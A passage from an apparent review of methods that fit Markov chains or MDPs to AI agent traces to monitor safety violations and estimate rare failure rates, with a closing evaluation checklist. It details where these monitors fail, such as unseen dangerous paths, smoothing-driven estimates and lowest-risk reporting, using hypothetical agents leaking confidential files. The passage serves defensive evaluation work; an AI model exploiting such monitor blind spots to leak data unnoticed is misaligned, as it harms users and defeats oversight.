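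The categories differ so much partly because of how the program labels violations. It counts a violation when an agent has read sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network, such as sending an email. It can't read the email, so it counts a violation even if the agent removed all personal details. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks. If a task involves reading customer records and sending a summary, the label may mostly show that the agent did what it was asked.

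The results provide little evidence about how well the monitor detects rare failures. The two technical categories contain six violations, about four of which were in the training data. By the reasoning above, the two violations that the monitor missed were probably the only technical ones in the test set. If so, a company that uses the monitor for coding agents has no evidence from these results that it detects technical violations.

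### TraceToChain: a good fit to synthetic data

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, which estimates how reliably an agent completes its tasks. It groups similar recorded steps into clusters and fits a smoothed Markov chain with the clusters as states. Unlike SafetyDrift's chain, this one has separate end states for success and failure.

TraceToChain also tests its own chain and rejects it if either of two tests fails:

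- The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which like BIC rewards fit and penalises size, must prefer the first-order chain to a second-order one.
- A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, must find no significant difference between the predicted and recorded numbers of steps to success.

Requiring a first-order Markov chain to pass both the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the AIC comparison is sensible. In an experiment with 15 sets of traces from a second-order process, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test wrongly accepted a first-order chain every time, while AIC rejected it every time. Both tests accepted a first-order chain for all 30 sets of traces that came from one.

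Both tests can miss errors that matter for safety. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only successful runs, so a chain could pass even if it were wrong about how and when every failure happens. AIC can miss the effects of rare histories. With five states and two end states, the second-order chain has about 120 more parameters, so it gets a better AIC score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. In the earlier example with 4 leaks in 20 confidential runs, separating the two histories raised it by only 25. The second-order experiment was a much easier case because the memory affected all the traces.

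The main validation of TraceToChain used synthetic traces generated from a known Markov chain with added noise. For each of seven simulated agent frameworks, TraceToChain fitted a chain to 200 traces and predicted what fraction of another 200 would succeed within a given number of steps. The largest error was 0.053.

Such a result can't show whether the chain would reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. The error is 53 times as large as the failure rate, and there is an 82% chance that 200 test traces contain no such failure. With only 200 runs, even a perfect chain would have a typical error of about 0.035 where half of the runs have succeeded, so the test can't distinguish a perfect chain from one that is wrong by a few percentage points.

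Smoothing would also hide the true rate. Suppose the 200 fitting traces contain no failure and visit each of five states 300 times in total. Adding 1 to every transition count gives each state a failure probability of 1/307. A run visits 7.5 states on average, so the chain's failure probability is about 2.4%, or 24 times the true rate of 0.1%. This overestimates the risk, which is the safer error, but the estimate comes from the smoothing rule and would be about the same if the agent never failed.

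*Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges much of this. It describes the test as controlled recovery from a true Markov chain, which doesn't prove that working agents' traces are Markov. It leaves the same test on recordings from real benchmarks for future work, because those recordings lack consistent descriptions of each step.

### AgentGuard and TriCEGAR: models that update during use

ProbGuard's chain stays fixed once the agent is in use. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) instead proposes updating an MDP after every action. The developer defines the states, and the model checker Storm periodically recomputes quantities such as the highest probability of success. This could reveal a change in behaviour that a fixed model would miss.

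Koohestani connected AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs. The example includes figures such as a 75% chance that the agent searches the code after forming a hypothesis. It shows that the parts work together, but includes no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison of predicted with actual failures. Koohestani also notes that the method can't prove anything about paths the agent hasn't taken.

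*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written states with a decision tree. The program builds the tree from the questions that best predict which tool the agent will use next, so it can leave out the one that matters for safety. If an agent uses the email tool equally often after reading confidential and public files, the file type doesn't help predict the next tool, and the program has no basis for including it in the tree.

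TriCEGAR assigns probability zero to transitions that don't occur in the traces. It also reports the *lowest* probability of failure under any choice of tools, whereas an analyst checking safety needs the highest. Suppose that an agent with a confidential file open can send it to a colleague, which is safe, or to a stranger, which is a leak. The lowest failure probability is 0 and the highest is 1. A warning based on the lowest would not go off, because the agent could choose the safe option.

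The planned refinement step has a similar bias. If the model contains a path to failure that no recorded run followed, TriCEGAR treats it as unsupported and splits states to remove it. This is a reasonable way to make the model match the log, but the path may be a real failure that is missing from the log. Koohestani and colleagues say that a favourable verdict covers only the observed traces. An analyst could reach that verdict by checking the traces directly, without a model.

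The program was tested on 1,000 randomly generated sequences of file operations and 1,000 sequences with deliberate anomalies, such as extreme lengths or unusual proportions of reading and writing. It detected both kinds of anomaly, but raised many false alarms about the proportions. The paper gives no rates, and the program did not yet include the refinement step, which is meant to reduce false alarms.

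### Using token probabilities instead of traces

A behaviour missing from the traces has no effect on any of these models. The method described earlier from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, September 2026) avoids this problem by building the chain from a network's own token probabilities. If the paths it keeps violate a requirement with probability $v$, and the paths it cuts off have total probability $c$, the network's true violation probability is between $v$ and $v + c$.

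They applied this to a small network that plans manufacturing steps and has a vocabulary of 53 tokens. A version trained on 15% of the data already made no mistakes on its test set, but the program had cut off continuations that held, on average, 9.3% of its probability. For the best version, this fell to 2.6%.

Neither version put the steps in the wrong order on any retained path. A chain fitted to traces would have given a violation probability of zero. This method gives a range of 0 to 2.6% on average for the best version. Spieker and colleagues write that a zero on the retained paths doesn't certify that violations are absent.

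The range is valid but still too wide for rare failures. Even when much less likely continuations were kept, about 1.9% of the probability remained hidden, because it was spread over a large number of very unlikely sequences. To certify a failure rate below one in 1,000, the hidden probability would have to be at least 19 times smaller.

The method is also far from practical for an office agent. For a network that writes chemical formulas using a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, building the chain took eight minutes per prompt on average, and the program stopped each path after 20 tokens. An agent's language model has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens and may write thousands of tokens in a run. The model's developer may not make its token probabilities available, and there are no probabilities for the emails the agent will receive.

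### Testing predictions of rare failures

Other recent work on agent traces, such as Cho and colleagues', aims to predict failed tasks rather than safety violations. In one of their tests, a single automaton accepted all the recorded behaviour of four language models on the same customer-service benchmark. This suggests that the tools and instructions determine most of an agent's structure. The automaton alone therefore can't show which model is safest, since that may depend on how often each one takes the same dangerous path.

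None of the evaluations of ProbGuard, SafetyDrift, TraceToChain, AgentGuard or TriCEGAR compares a predicted rate of rare failures with a measured one. Most research on rare failures does not use a learned chain. Reichherzer and colleagues note that even 2,000 runs of a model typically contain no failure. By comparison, Wang and Wei fitted each of their chains to 30 traces, and Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to a modified language model, as some of the methods described earlier do. The search for a suitable modification can also reveal how the failure happens.

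Such predictions are difficult to score. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000 and a chain predicts zero, the squared error is only one in a million, which looks excellent. A logarithmic score gives the same prediction an infinite penalty, so a single prediction of zero makes the average infinite too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero, penalises errors of the same proportion about equally whether the event is rare or very rare, and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. The last option suits safety work, where an underestimate is usually more dangerous.

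A first test of an agent model could use failures that are common enough to count directly. An analyst could fit a Markov chain to 200 runs of an agent that fails about once in 100 runs, use it to predict the failure rate for several tasks, and count the failures in 5,000 new runs of each task. That should produce around 50 failures per task, enough to show whether the chain predicts the failure rate better than the raw count from the original 200 runs.

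### A checklist for models of agents

Each of these questions would have exposed a weakness in at least one of the systems above.

1. Does the model have an end state for every way a run can end, including a safe finish?
2. How many recorded failures does each estimate rest on, within each type of task?
3. Is the number of traces at least what the stated guarantee requires, and is the permitted error smaller than the failure rate of interest?
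4. Does the guarantee cover the question the monitor asks, such as the risk from the current state?
5. What probability does a dangerous transition get if it never occurs in the traces, and does that number come from data or from a smoothing rule?
6. Do the fit tests include failed runs?
7. Does the reported figure give the highest risk under any choice of actions, or the lowest?
8. Does the monitor do better than a simple rule, such as one based on the type of task, or a safety reminder at every step?
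9. Do the test runs come from the real agent, on tasks that played no part in fitting the model?
10. Would someone who read the emails and files agree with the labels?
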